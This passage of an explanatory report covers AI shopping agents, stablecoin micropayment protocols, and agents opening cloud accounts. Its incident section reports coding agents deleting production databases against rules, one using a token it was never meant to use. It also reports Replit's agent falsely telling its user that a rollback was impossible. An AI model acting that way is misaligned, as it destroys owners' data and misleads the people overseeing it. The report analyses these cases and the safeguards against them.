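Some of these companies see value in agents if they can set the terms. Kohl's chief executive said in October that agent-driven shopping was small but drew customers who spent more than average. Amazon has its own agent, Buy For Me, which completes purchases on other merchants' sites with the customer's Amazon address and card. Some of those merchants objected when Amazon began testing it in 2025. A shop that lets in another company's agent may make the sale but lose the chance to show advertisements or recommend its own products, which could explain why a retailer would build its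 own agents and block those of other companies.

Bot checks may delay an AI agent without stopping it. AdNews' *Retailers unprepared for AI shopping agents* describes an Australian test of three browser agents in which nearly half of the runs met some form of human verification, but the agents completed 79% of their shopping tasks. At the electronics chain JB Hi-Fi, they finished in less than 2.2 minutes and chose the product with 97% accuracy. The share of sites with bot checks therefore overstates how many are out of agents' reach.

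An agent can get stuck even without an outright refusal. One Muse user asked for windscreen wipers from the car parts chain AutoZone. The purchase failed, and after 17 hours the agent suggested that the user order them from Amazon.

### Black Friday 2026

The weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026, was the first big sales period for several of these products. Companies published very different figures for that weekend, partly because they counted different things. Forter distinguishes visits that begin with a click in an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed itself.

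The software company Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of about $357 billion in worldwide spending over the week of Black Friday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Adobe measured 91% more AI-generated traffic to US shops than a year earlier, and Salesforce measured 123% more.

Stripe, whose Link wallet connects AI assistants to people's accounts, recorded about $20 million in orders by agents over the long weekend. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) takes this figure from the New York Times and compares it with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same weekend in 2025. Agents' share would then be about 0.05%, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew this year. At $218 each, the average for agent orders in Forter's data, $20 million would be about 92,000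 orders.

A higher estimate, which circulated widely, is that agents made 0.4% of online transactions and accounted for 0.2% of their value. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, attributes it to Forter, but the percentages don't fit Forter's own averages. They imply that an agent's order is worth half as much as a typical one, whereas Forter found that agents spent $218 per order, against $98 for direct purchases. At those averages, 0.4% of orders would be about 0.9% of value. The percentages may come from another dataset or combine figures from two. International Business Times also puts agents below 1% of transactions, and that upper limit seems safe.

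Purchases through agents grew fast from almost nothing. On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify reported that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but nobody has put a dollar figure on those sales, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*. These figures differ too much for the two companies to be measuring the same activity. Stripe's data show that agent spending was 95% higher than on the previous Friday and that a third of agent shoppers were using an agent to shop for the first time, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, since people buy more on Black Friday however they shop.

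Surprisingly, the share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through shops' ordinary web pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. The rest went through ACP or UCP. Forter first detected Muse in late September, and by the end of November Muse was placing 53% of all agent orders. Muse adds items to the basket and fills in the forms as a person would, as do xAI's Grok, with 19% of orders, and the smaller agent Instinct. Orders through the protocols probably still rose about fourfold, because total agent orders grew about sixteenfold over the autumn.

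An agent that buys through a shop's ordinary web page needs no agreement with the shop, which explains how Muse could grow so quickly. It also means that most agent purchases involve no checkout session and no mandate that the shop can see. A limited card token can still cap the amount if the agent types it into the form, but it is up to the model to check that the basket matches the user's instructions.

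People also use shopping agents to browse. Southern (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that most agent requests in the firm's data went to product and search pages rather than checkouts. Meta's own figures fit this. Muse passed 10 million users about six weeks after its launch in the US and Canada, and about a quarter of them shop with it, with an average order of about $200. If each of those 2.5 million people had placed one order of that size, the total would be $500 million, 25 times what Stripe recorded over the holiday weekend. The periods and payment routes differ, but much of this shopping probably ends without an order.

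These figures don't show why sales through agents are low. Only 23% of US adults trust AI to handle a payment for them, although 54% have used it for some shopping task, according to a survey for Visa that Wahba cites. Half of large shops refuse agents, and models often choose badly. Any of these could keep sales low, as could the fact that many people like to shop.

China offers some evidence that agents' access to shops matters. According to Forrester, Alipay, Alibaba's payment affiliate, said in February 2026 that its AI Pay service had reached 120 million transactions, mainly for food and drink ordered through Alibaba's Qwen app. Companies in the same group provide the model, the shop and the wallet, so they don't have to persuade outside shops to admit their agent. The comparison is loose, because someone who orders a coffee in a chat and confirms the payment delegates much less than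 someone who lets an agent choose a television.

### Who pays for a mistake

If the agent buys the wrong shoes, the simplest remedy is to return them. Liability becomes a serious question when the shop won't take them back or the money has gone to the wrong person. Companies have begun to address liability in their terms, mostly in ways that protect themselves.

凤凰网 lists three companies' positions on AI agents. Best Buy's terms exclude responsibility for agents' errors. American Express plans to protect customers against erroneous charges by agents, but only for eligible transactions by agents registered with it. JPMorgan Chase forbids outside agents from operating customers' accounts. If an unregistered agent makes a mistake while shopping on Best Buy's website with a customer's ordinary card, Best Buy does not accept responsibility, and the American Express protection would presumably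 not apply.

Bank transfers carry more risk than card payments because a customer can usually dispute a card charge, while a transfer to the wrong account may be hard to recover. Major US banks are changing their terms to make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings. Banks have already detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts, CBS News reported in October in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. A month earlier, a coalition of banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, according to Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026).

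The banks' position has some logic, because card fraud rules protect people from charges they did not authorise. It is difficult to call a purchase unauthorised when the customer set up the agent, gave it the card and told it to shop. But customers are also the least able to find out why the agent made a particular choice, and if they bear the cost, the companies that build the agents have less reason to prevent mistakes.

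A signed mandate would settle some of these disputes, though not always in the customer's favour. If the user set a limit of $100 and the agent paid $103, the mandate supports a refund. If the agent paid $95 for shoes that match everything in the mandate but don't suit the user, the mandate is evidence that the user agreed to the purchase. Mistakes can be more expensive in travel, where the average agent order on Forter's network is $509 and a ticket for the wrong date may be impossible to return.

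## Paying for online services with stablecoins

Cards suit an agent that buys a television for several hundred dollars, but they hardly work for an agent looking for sales leads, which might need to read forty web pages through a scraping service that charges a cent per page. Developers have therefore built a separate way for software to pay for small online services, using stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. The transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

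The most widely used version is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed and launched in May 2025. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved for paid content in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. Coinbase has since given the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so other companies can run it too.

### A one-cent purchase, step by step

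Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the sequence. For one scraped page, it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's program sends an ordinary web request for the page.
2. The scraping service's server answers "402 Payment Required" and states its terms, such as one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to a given address.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for that transfer, and the program repeats the request with the signature attached.
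4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain side of the payment. The facilitator checks it against the terms.
5. The server scrapes the page. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network fee (known as gas) and waits for confirmation.
6. The server returns the page with a receipt.

The signature covers the amount, the recipient, the network and an expiry time, so neither the seller nor the facilitator can change them afterwards. The exchange also works for MCP tools. A paid tool first returns an error that contains the price, and the agent's program calls it again with a signed payment.

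Sellers have to carry out steps 4 to 6 in the right order. Jin and colleagues found a bug report about software that ran the job after checking the signature but never collected the money, and another about software that kept the finished work available after the transfer failed.

### Why not use a card?

Stripe's standard rate for online card payments in the US is 2.9% plus 30 cents. Charging a card separately for each of the forty pages would cost the seller about $12 in fees on 40 cents of sales. Coinbase's facilitator charges the seller a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month, or at most 4 cents for the forty pages. That is still too much for services priced at a tenth of a cent, because the fee takes the whole payment.

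A seller can spread the card fee over many calls by selling $20 of credit at a time. But then somebody has to open an account, enter a card and copy a key into the agent's settings, and repeat this for every other service. With x402, an agent with a funded wallet can pay for a service on its first call. x402 therefore mostly eases the credentials condition, one of the five conditions for bringing about an effect, because a single balance replaces many separate keys.

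Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes services that agents can buy with stablecoins. Firecrawl charges a cent per query for web scraping, Browserbase sells browser sessions, and Freepik sells image generation. StableEnrich bundles business data from several providers for sales teams, whose agents pay a few cents per request. Levine, who invests in such companies at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, bought the data for the article this way for $0.47.

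Most of these services supply information or computing. The payment changes somebody's balance, but the agent usually gets information in return.

### No chargebacks, and often no approval

An x402 payment made under the usual schemes is irreversible once it settles. If a scraping service returns a blank page, the buyer can't dispute the charge with a bank and must rely on the seller for a refund. Coinbase acknowledges that this protects sellers and leaves buyers to choose carefully whom they pay. It screens payments against sanctions lists and for signs of financial crime, but it doesn't check that a service delivers what it sold.

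An agent that retries a slow payment may pay for the same page twice. Each signed authorisation can be used only once, but if the agent signs a new one while the first is still pending, both payments may go through.

No person has to approve the payment, and Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), from the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, points out that the sequence has no stage for controls such as a confirmation step or a review queue. Fraud checks designed around people are also poorly suited to such small payments. A faulty agent could lose $100 in 10,000 payments of one cent, and no single payment would look large enough to investigate. Developers can cap the loss with a spending limit in the agent's wallet software.

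Liability is as unsettled here as it is for shopping agents, and disputes are harder to resolve. Visa notes that chargeback rules are designed for a recognisable order, which is hard to find among thousands of payments an hour.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, launched a rival to x402 called the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) on 18 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*. MPP starts with the same 402 reply but isn't tied to blockchains. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* says a server can accept cards, stablecoins or Bitcoin over the Lightning network. Card payments normally keep the card provider's dispute process, which gives buyers some of the protection that x402 lacks. Buyers who pay with stablecoins have much the same protection as under x402. MPP's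 *Refunds* says the protocol has no refund procedure of its own, and the seller has to transfer the money back.

MPP also lets an agent open a session, in which it deposits, say, $5 and signs a small voucher for each request. The server checks the vouchers itself and later collects the total in one blockchain transfer, which makes prices as low as a hundredth of a cent workable. x402 has a batch scheme too, as MPP's makers acknowledge in their side-by-side comparison, although elsewhere they claim an advantage over x402 by saying that it needs a blockchain transaction for every request. Coinbase has withdrawn support for x402's batch scheme from its server software after finding that a server could accept a buyer's payment without the seller ever receiving it.

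The two protocols may well coexist, since one server can offer both. Little is known about how much people use MPP. Visa counted 115,000 transactions totaling about $25,000 in MPP's first few weeks. Dune's public dataset, *Agentic payments*, covers MPP payments only on Tempo's blockchain, so it omits card payments. Sessions and batches will make blockchain counts less informative over time, because one recorded transfer may represent thousands of purchases.

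### Payments that never leave home

x402's supporters cite hundreds of millions of payments as evidence that agents have become customers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tested that by examining every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the blockchain where most of the activity takes place, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136,708,672 payments in those 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each.

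They then asked whether the money reached anyone other than its senders. Suppose someone puts $50 into each of ten wallets, and each wallet pays one cent to an eleventh wallet 5,000 times. The eleventh wallet then returns the $500 to its source. The blockchain now contains 50,000 payments, although nobody has bought anything.

To find such arrangements, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet got its first money and where the recipients sent their takings. They grouped wallets into a cluster when the wallets shared an unusual funder, meaning one that funded little besides that group, or had addresses with an improbable pattern in common. They left out exchanges and other services that fund wallets for the general public. Then they sorted the payments:

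| Category | Test | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator named lnpay, which gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet, and 98.34% of the $415,765 it received went back to the original funder. Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remaining $6,917 left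 the cluster.

The internal category is the most open to dispute, because a company that holds wallets for its customers' agents would also fund them from one account, and real customers might be paying it some other way. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business off the blockchain. They argue that the payments still cannot count as sales to independent buyers, just as entries in Stripe's internal ledger don't count as purchases. If they count every cluster identified by shared funding alone as genuine, fictitious and internal payments together fall from 85% of the total to 72%.

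Independent demand therefore lies somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all payments that could not be proved fictitious. The lower figure includes only the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Actual demand could be lower still, because a seller can pay its own service from a wallet that nobody has linked to it. Some of the remaining unattributed money may also be genuine demand, because its recipients may be private services that never joined the catalogue.

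Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range with a statistical model, which classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This result adds little because the model learned from people's judgements of payment patterns, and a real agent would also produce the patterns that look suspicious to people, such as frequent, regular and tiny payments.

### What it costs to fake a payment

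Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in gas fees, or about a quarter of a cent per payment. They multiplied the average fee from 39 sampled transactions by the number of payments and the price of ether, the currency in which Base charges its fees. Because fees vary a lot, their estimate ranges from $96,000 to $554,000. A larger sample spread across the months produced a total of about $143,000.

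The facilitators paid this gas. The people making the payments needed some money to circulate, but they got nearly all of it back. They could also gain from making the payments, because public rankings order services by number of transactions and some crypto tokens are marketed on their payment volume.

Two patterns support this explanation. First, the number of distinct payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. A growing market would normally attract more buyers. Second, the largest sustained fall in daily payments began on 1 January 2026, the day Coinbase started charging its fee of a tenth of a cent. Some of the big wallet groups were shutting down that month, so the fee may not be the only cause.

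### Telling an agent from a script

Even a payment between strangers may not involve AI, because x402 works with any program that can sign a payment. A blockchain records who paid, who received the money, how much and when. An agent that decides to scrape a page leaves the same record as a ten-line script that scrapes it every morning.

Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share, starting from 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million. Hodge then applied two tests to the remaining payments. The permissive test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have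 paid more than one seller. The permissive test classed 7.5% of the remaining money (about $1.9 million) as agentic, and the strict test 0.6% (about $150,000).

Both tests could mistake an agent for a script or a script for an agent. An agent that uses Firecrawl all day pays one cent every time, so Hodge's method treats it as a script, as Hodge acknowledges. A script that buys from two services with variable prices could pass as an agent. The register doesn't help much. Xiong, Li and colleagues found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that only 3% to 15% of its entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with at least one service address.

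Ling and colleagues also found that payers of listed services tended to be active at particular hours of the day, while wallets in the clusters paid at an almost constant rate around the clock. People may be starting many of the more credible purchases during their working day, perhaps by giving an agent a task. However, a script on a daily timer would also produce a daily pattern.

### Why the totals disagree

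Levine compares three figures for x402 payments over the same 30 days. The protocol's own website reports $24 million, and the data company Allium reports $3 million. An analyst at Artemis, another data company, got $1.6 million after removing wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an x402 payment. The type of signed transfer that x402 uses is older than the protocol, and other businesses use it for much larger sums.

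Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every such transfer on five blockchains in August 2026 and found that 88% of the money went through a single service that moves USDC between blockchains. The other studies leave out that service's transfers because they count only those that known x402 facilitators submitted.

| Estimate | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
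| Bitquery, all signed transfers | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Hodge, before screening | Three blockchains, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after screening | Same | Not given | $25.6 million |
| Hodge, judged agentic | Same | Not given | $0.15–1.9 million |
| Ling and colleagues, all | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
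| Ling and colleagues, not proven fictitious | Same | 107.7 million | $20.3 million |
| Ling and colleagues, unattributed | Same | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | From May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |

Visa and Artemis removed the wash trades and tests they could identify, which left 109.6 million payments. That is over five times as many as Ling and colleagues leave unattributed, so Visa and Artemis's filter probably keeps many payments that Ling and colleagues would class as internal. Visa's totals give an average payment of about 14 cents, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. The typical payment is that small (Bitquery's median on Base is 0.6 cents), but a few large ones raise the average.

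Jin and colleagues did not filter payments by payer. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in the 52 days to early September, nearly three times a second. If those payments went through facilitators that Jin and colleagues tracked, this wallet made over a third of the 11.6 million payments they counted. It may belong to a real customer buying a lot of data, but one customer's payments are not evidence of a broad market.

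I put the most weight on measurements of money that reaches outsiders, because payment counts are easy to inflate. Those measurements support a total of at most the low tens of millions of dollars since x402 began, and possibly far less.

### Listed services and paid ones

Coinbase's catalogue, the Bazaar, lets agents search for services that accept x402. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base. Ling and colleagues checked how many had customers:

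| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Distinct addresses that would receive the money | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had earned at least $10 in total | 249 |

Duplication accounts for most of the drop from 25,163 to 811. Two sellers had generated 77% of the listings from templates and together earned about $2,234. Coinbase lists a service automatically after one successful payment, which can be the developer's own test. The 624 addresses that had received any money had median earnings of $3.96.

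Many of the services also seemed to be offline. Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and 474 (52%) replied with a demand for payment. The true share of working hosts is probably higher, because some of the others may have worked for an agent that sent a different kind of request.

Bitquery's August data, which include sellers outside the catalogue, show a small group with steady business. Of about 80,000 addresses that took a payment on Base in July, fewer than 6% took one in August. But of the roughly 1,300 that took at least ten payments in July, about three quarters were still selling in August.

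The number of listings therefore greatly overstates how many different things agents can buy, and overstates how much they actually buy even more. The same caution applies to Stein's count of 1,578 public MCP servers able to execute payments. But low sales are much weaker evidence about what a single agent could do, because an agent with a funded wallet needs only one working scraper and can buy from a working service that has never had a customer.

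## Opening cloud accounts, deploying software and deleting it

Unlike a page bought from a scraping service, a rented server keeps running and costing money until somebody shuts it down. Companies that rent out servers therefore usually want an account holder they can bill and contact.

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and databases in a provider's data centres over the internet. It was the first large field in which software could make lasting changes through an API. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out servers this way in 2006. A programmer can write a script that starts fifty servers before a sale and deletes them afterwards. Many companies also use software to deploy each new version of their product, putting the code on the servers that customers use. By the time language models could call tools, APIs already existed for creating databases and registering domain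 names such as example.com.

Those scripts worked because a person had already opened an account, entered a card number and copied a key into the settings. An agent with such a key could make the same calls. Without one, a coding agent could write a complete web application but then had to wait for its user to sign up with a provider. According to Cloudflare (2026), the agent lacked an account, a way to pay and an API token (a credential for the provider's API).

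### From a Stripe login to a live website

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol that supplies all three. Developers use it through Stripe Projects, an add-on to Stripe's command-line tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to build a booking site for a pottery studio and put it at a new address:

1. The user signs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent requests the catalogue, a machine-readable list of the services each provider offers. It picks Cloudflare for hosting and for the domain name.
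3. The agent runs a command to add each service. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the user's identity.
4. If Cloudflare has no account under the user's email address, it opens one. If it has one, the user gets a page asking whether to let Stripe's tool use it.
5. Cloudflare returns an API token, which Stripe's tool stores and makes available to the agent.
6. For the domain name, Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare charges.
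7. The agent uses the API token to upload the site, which then runs at the new address.

Any platform whose users sign in can take Stripe's place in this sequence. For example, a company that makes a coding agent could open a Cloudflare account for each user with one API call, and the users might never visit Cloudflare's website.

### Steps that still need a person

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that people still take: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms of service, setting up payment, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the main version of the software. The merge decision is a habit of software teams rather than part of the protocol, which covers only finding services, proving identity and paying.

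A user can do most of the rest in advance. Stripe recommends signing in, linking any existing accounts and adding a card before starting the agent, so that no browser window interrupts the work. Stripe's tool also has an option that accepts providers' terms without asking, and another that answers yes to confirmation prompts. Cloudflare says people must accept its terms, but an agent that uses the first option can complete that step without anyone reading them.

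Cloudflare relies on Stripe to vouch for new customers, so Stripe presumably has to do more of the work of keeping out fraudsters. InfoQ quotes one commenter who said sarcastically that having to register domains by hand had been holding back their fraud.

### What the $100 cap covers

By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider. In Stripe's example, three providers charge $100 each, for a total of $300. Stripe's documentation listed 66 providers in late November 2026, so the default would in theory allow $6,600 a month. Users can change the limit for all providers or for a single one.

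InfoQ also quotes the developer Patrick Hughes, who describes an agent that repeats a failing call overnight and runs up $400 on a $5 task. The default cap of $100 per provider would prevent a loss that large unless the agent used at least four providers or had a higher limit.

The cap is less useful against purchases that are cheap but wrong. A domain costs far less than $100, and the buyer usually cannot return it. Hughes's other example is an agent that buys acme-corp.io for a user who meant acme.io. A commenter on the forum Hacker News spotted a similar mistake in Cloudflare's demonstration video, where the prompt specified superseal.club but the agent registered superseal.cc.

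### More providers, but not the largest clouds

Stripe Projects had 32 providers when Stripe opened it to everyone in April, and 49 by June, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. By November it had 66, including the website builders Wix, Squarespace and WordPress.com, the monitoring company Datadog, and several more database companies. Some additions extend beyond computing, such as AgentPhone and Quo, which offer communications services, and PostalForm, which sends letters by post. Two of the original 32, Hugging Face and Sentry, had left the list by then.

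Banna reports that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources sent through Stripe's command-line tool. This figure covers all uses of the tool, including ordinary payment work, so it gives little idea of how many cloud accounts agents open.

AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud are not on Stripe's list. In May 2026, InfoQ noted that all three still required a person to open an account.

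AWS has instead given agents wide access to accounts that people have already opened. That same month, it released an MCP server with a tool that can carry out any of AWS's more than 15,000 API operations, using the user's existing credentials. A second tool runs short scripts that combine several calls. An administrator can give the agent read-only access while the user can still make changes, and AWS logs the agent's calls for later review.

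AWS also acknowledges that coding agents tend to write permission policies far broader than necessary. These policies determine what each person or program in an account may do. An agent that sets up a system may therefore grant excessive permissions that another agent later uses.

On 30 November, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* that agents can now buy software on the AWS marketplace. Customers in the US also no longer need an AWS account to buy some products there and can use an email address and a card instead. By that week's AWS conference, Hof (2026) was counting agents among the company's customers in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*.

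### Deleting with the same tools

A spending cap does nothing to prevent deletion, because deleting a database is free. With Stripe Projects, the commands for creating and deleting one differ by a single word:

```
stripe projects add supabase/project
stripe projects remove supabase/project
```

The second command deletes the database at the provider, and Stripe warns that the user cannot undo the deletion. An agent has legitimate reasons to use the command, since a forgotten test server can cost money for months. But if the agent adds the option that answers yes to prompts, the command deletes the database without the user's confirmation.

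Cloud providers designed their APIs mainly for scripts, which would hang at a confirmation prompt if no one was there to answer it. An agent may decide to delete something partway through a task because of a wrong guess, and the API handles its request like a script's, without asking for confirmation.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks agents complete safely. Readers can learn more about causes from individual cases, especially when both the customer and the provider have publicly described what happened.

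### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane describes what happened from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

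The agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched the computer for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove domain names at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The agent sent Railway one request with the token, the name of the delete operation and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume, which held both the live database that customers used and the backups, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

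The rental firms found out on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of Crane's newer customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database.

The deletion also made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, and more than 30 hours later Crane had still not heard from Railway whether it could recover anything. Railway recovered the data by Monday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

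Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind, partly because the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the three kinds limit where a token works but don't limit which operations it allows, so a token for managing a live service's domain names might still have been able to delete that service's database.

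Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. It encourages agents to connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token from a file, and it could have bypassed the MCP server the same way. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

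Crane's project settings also told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation fits the events, but a model can write a convincing explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate. The rules were only part of the model's input, and Railway's system had no way to enforce them.

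Stripe Projects reduces this risk by having agents work in a development environment by default. Banna says this keeps production safe even if an agent does something it wasn't meant to. But the protection depends on what else is on the computer. Stripe's tool writes credentials to unencrypted files that only the user's account can read, and a coding agent usually runs under that account. If the folder contains a file of production credentials, the agent can probably read it, much as the PocketOS agent read Crane's token.

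### A rollback that worked after all

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it. Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything.

When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent wrongly answered that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he could have lost the data permanently.

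Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, so its ordinary access covered both environments and it didn't need a forgotten token. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the live code.

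### Amazon and the Kiro outage

AWS had a smaller incident in mid-December 2025 involving its own coding tool, Kiro. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report. The interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud bills, in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*.

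Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible way to repair a test system, because making a clean copy takes less work than finding the fault. Doing the same to a live service takes it offline until the new copy works.

Amazon rejected the report's account of the cause and attributed the outage to user error, in the form of a role with misconfigured permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the outage, and it denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

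The two accounts of the December incident differ less than the dispute over them suggests. AWS called AI's involvement a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, but that doesn't rule out Kiro having made the change. Employees quoted in the Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody else had to approve the changes. Amazon confirmed that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. So Kiro apparently chose the action, and the engineer's permissions allowed it.

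An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but it is unclear whether one would have. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The engineer may have turned that setting off or approved the plan, but which of these happened is unclear from Amazon's statement. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production.

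### What would have prevented each loss

The three cases had different weak points, so no single safeguard would have dealt with all of them equally well:

| Case | Narrower access | Approval by another person | Backups out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it by excluding live data | Probably would have prevented it | A rollback restored the data |
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it if the token allowed only domain changes | Probably would have prevented it | Off-site copies restored the data after about three days |
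| Kiro | Would have prevented it, by Amazon's account | Might have prevented it | Little help, because the reported harm was time offline |

Requiring approval looks like the most general remedy, but only if the agent cannot give it. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Stripe's option to answer yes automatically lets an agent confirm its own actions, although scripts need something like it. Even a human's approval might not have worked in the Kiro case, because a reviewer might have agreed that recreating the environment was the right repair.

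A credential that can delete data must not also be able to delete its backups. This was true before AI agents. Google Cloud once deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, even though there were copies in more than one region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* reports that the fund had kept other backups outside Google's cloud.

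In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported a less fortunate case, in which Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the model unrestricted permissions, and the backups restored only part of the data.

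## Ordering experiments from remote laboratories

A cloud laboratory rents out laboratory work much as a cloud provider rents out servers. The customer uses software to describe an experiment, the laboratory's robots and staff carry it out on site, and the customer receives the data. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta write in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025) that such laboratories first appeared in the US and the UK, followed by China, Canada and Singapore.

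An experiment takes hours or days and uses up chemicals, so a mistake in the order wastes time and materials. A cloud server, by contrast, is ready in minutes, and the provider can later wipe it and rent it to someone else.

### From an order to an experiment

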